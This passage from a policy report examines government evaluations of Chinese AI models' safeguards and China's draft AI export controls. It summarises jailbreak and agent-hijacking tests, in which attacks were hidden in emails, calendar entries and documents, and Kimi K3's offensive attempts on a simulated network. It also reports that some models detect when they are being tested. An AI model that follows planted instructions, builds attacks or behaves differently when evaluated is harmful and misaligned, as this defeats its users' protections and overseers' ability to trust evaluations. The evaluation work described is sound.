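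| Hijacking an agent with known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking an agent with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks on one task, repeated five times | Held out longer than other open models, but less well than closed US models |

In the first two rows, GLM-5.2 usually refused requests that sounded criminal but would build an attack when the request looked like an ordinary technical exercise. Jailbreaks often made its answers to harmful questions less detailed, so a successful jailbreak wasn't always much use to an attacker.

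CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters on, as the public uses them. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, because that is what someone hosting the model would get by default. The comparison reflects what users of each model get by default, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse or measure the safeguards on Z.ai's own online service, which may differ. Anyone who hosts an open model can also remove its refusals, so even a model that scores well offers limited protection against a determined user.

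*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a newer report on joint tests by the British and American government evaluators, covers only the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build software attacks or carry out offensive operations. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5.

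The evaluators had switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full abilities, so those models' scores don't show that American safeguards also failed. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the evaluators called their results preliminary.

Some of these results may overstate how safe the models are. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Fangcun gave the same warning about its own tests of DeepSeek.

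### Other explanations for weak safeguards

A weak result may not mean that the developer never received the relevant safety research. Z.ai is on the Entity List, while DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't known to be. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biology questions than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that CAISI tested, and it appeared more resistant to hijacking. This is only one comparison of a few models, but if access to private American advice were the main constraint, one would expect the listed company to do worse.

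DeepSeek's own progress also suggests that its safety problems weren't simply due to a lack of information. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash behaved more safely than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and dangerous tools. DeepSeek could read much the same American papers before and after the improvement, so it probably improved by putting more effort into safety or learning from its own mistakes.

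Limited computing power may explain some weaknesses. Filters like Anthropic's need extra computing power every time someone uses the model, and Chinese companies have less to spare. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States, and reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

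Open release also weakens the incentive to build filters, because users who download a model's weights don't have to install the filter supplied with them, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can keep its filter in place. A company that releases weights can instead train the model to refuse, but refusals that annoy legitimate users may send them to a competitor.

Chinese companies may also have been working on different problems. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Beijing has historically prioritized "content security", which means stopping AI systems from producing politically sensitive or ideologically undesirable material. A model built with that priority may satisfy Chinese regulators but still do badly on an American biology test. The essay adds that this focus is widening. In September 2025, Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework with warnings about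 weapons and self-replicating models.

Missing information is a more convincing explanation in biology than in most areas. American developers withhold the questions and training examples that would show which biological details a model should refuse to give, and a Chinese company without its own specialists might struggle to recreate this material. But CAISI's result doesn't show whether this explanation or one of the others is right. Better evidence would be a Chinese developer's account of trying a published safeguard and finding an important part missing, or of rejecting it because it cost too much.

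### Blocked websites and banned users

Some barriers are unrelated to the EAR. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, became inaccessible from mainland China in 2023. Chinese developers can often get the same files from copies elsewhere or from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, but a copy may lack the latest corrections or the discussion that explains a bug. Chinese companies still publish on Hugging Face for foreign users, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from it.

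American companies also turn away Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its API in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses headquartered in China.

These bans make published research harder to use, even though anyone can read it. Many evaluation programs use a second AI model to conduct the conversation or grade the answers. If the grader is Claude, a Chinese team has to substitute another model, and its scores may not be comparable. The team also can't check a claim about Claude by repeating the test. It could use an American open-weight model instead, but that wouldn't help it study the safeguards of the best closed models.

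### What Chinese companies publish in return

Americans can learn a good deal from Chinese releases. According to the National Law Review, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, so American researchers can modify it and publish the result.

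Chinese developers, like American ones, leave a lot out of what they publish. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, lists three things about Moonshot's Kimi K3 as undisclosed: the size of its training data, the methods for collecting and labelling that data, and the details of its testing data. A researcher with the weights can check what the model refuses to do, but she can't tell whether Moonshot removed dangerous material from the training data.

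China has proposed its own controls on some of this material. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Six would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The public could comment until 15 November (經濟通, *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術*, 2026). No final version appears to be public as of December.

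The draft would restrict exports of the weights, source code and other core technology of the most advanced models. A model would qualify if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures that include "safety performance", so a model could need an export licence because it is among the safest. ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, exceeded the size threshold.

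Some safety tools are themselves on the list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the restricted technologies include systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 percent accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch). AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities would also need a licence if they meet certain benchmarks.

In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said the controls would not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It would automatically license new open-source releases of restricted technology, exports for joint research "using overseas resources", and exports for work on international standards. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could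 go ahead once the company registers them.

The EAR ordinarily lets an American company post technology online without permission, but the Chinese draft would treat releasing a restricted model as an export, though the government expects to approve it automatically. Akin describes automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so a company apparently couldn't use one to publish something on the prohibited list.

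The catalogue is still a draft, but exporters already have to register before exporting anything on it. The requirement covers selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration isn't a licence, and that companies can't yet rely on the proposed exemptions.

Those categories don't make clear whether an open release requires registration, since nobody signs a contract with each person who downloads a model. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. In practice, companies have been registering. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays an account from China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The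 broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, but its account suggests that registration wasn't blocking releases.

| What a Chinese group shares with Americans | Under the draft catalogue | Under interim registration |
|---|---|---|
| A paper or model that is already public | Outside the controls | Probably none needed |
| A new open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence | Companies have registered |
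| Online access to a restricted model, without the weights | Outside the controls on models | Not among the listed categories |
| The private weights of a restricted model | Licence needed, possibly automatic for joint research | Needed if the group licenses the weights for use abroad |
| An unpublished safety method that isn't on the list | Outside the new controls | None under this measure |

The third row matters for outside testing. An American evaluator could query a restricted Chinese model over the internet, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek, without the developer needing a licence. But if she needed the unreleased weights to study the model's internals, the developer would have to comply with the export rules.

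Private research exchange is the least certain case. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a 2025 guide by Chinese lawyers, says Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The definition includes technical services, but the law doesn't specify how much cross-border access counts. A university project with American partners could fall within the definition, though a casual conversation between scientists fits it less easily. Most safety methods aren't on the draft list, so sharing them wouldn't require a licence under it. But a Shanghai team wanting to send an American partner an unpublished, highly accurate deepfake detector would have to consider registration now and a licence later, unless it published the detector first under the proposed automatic procedure.
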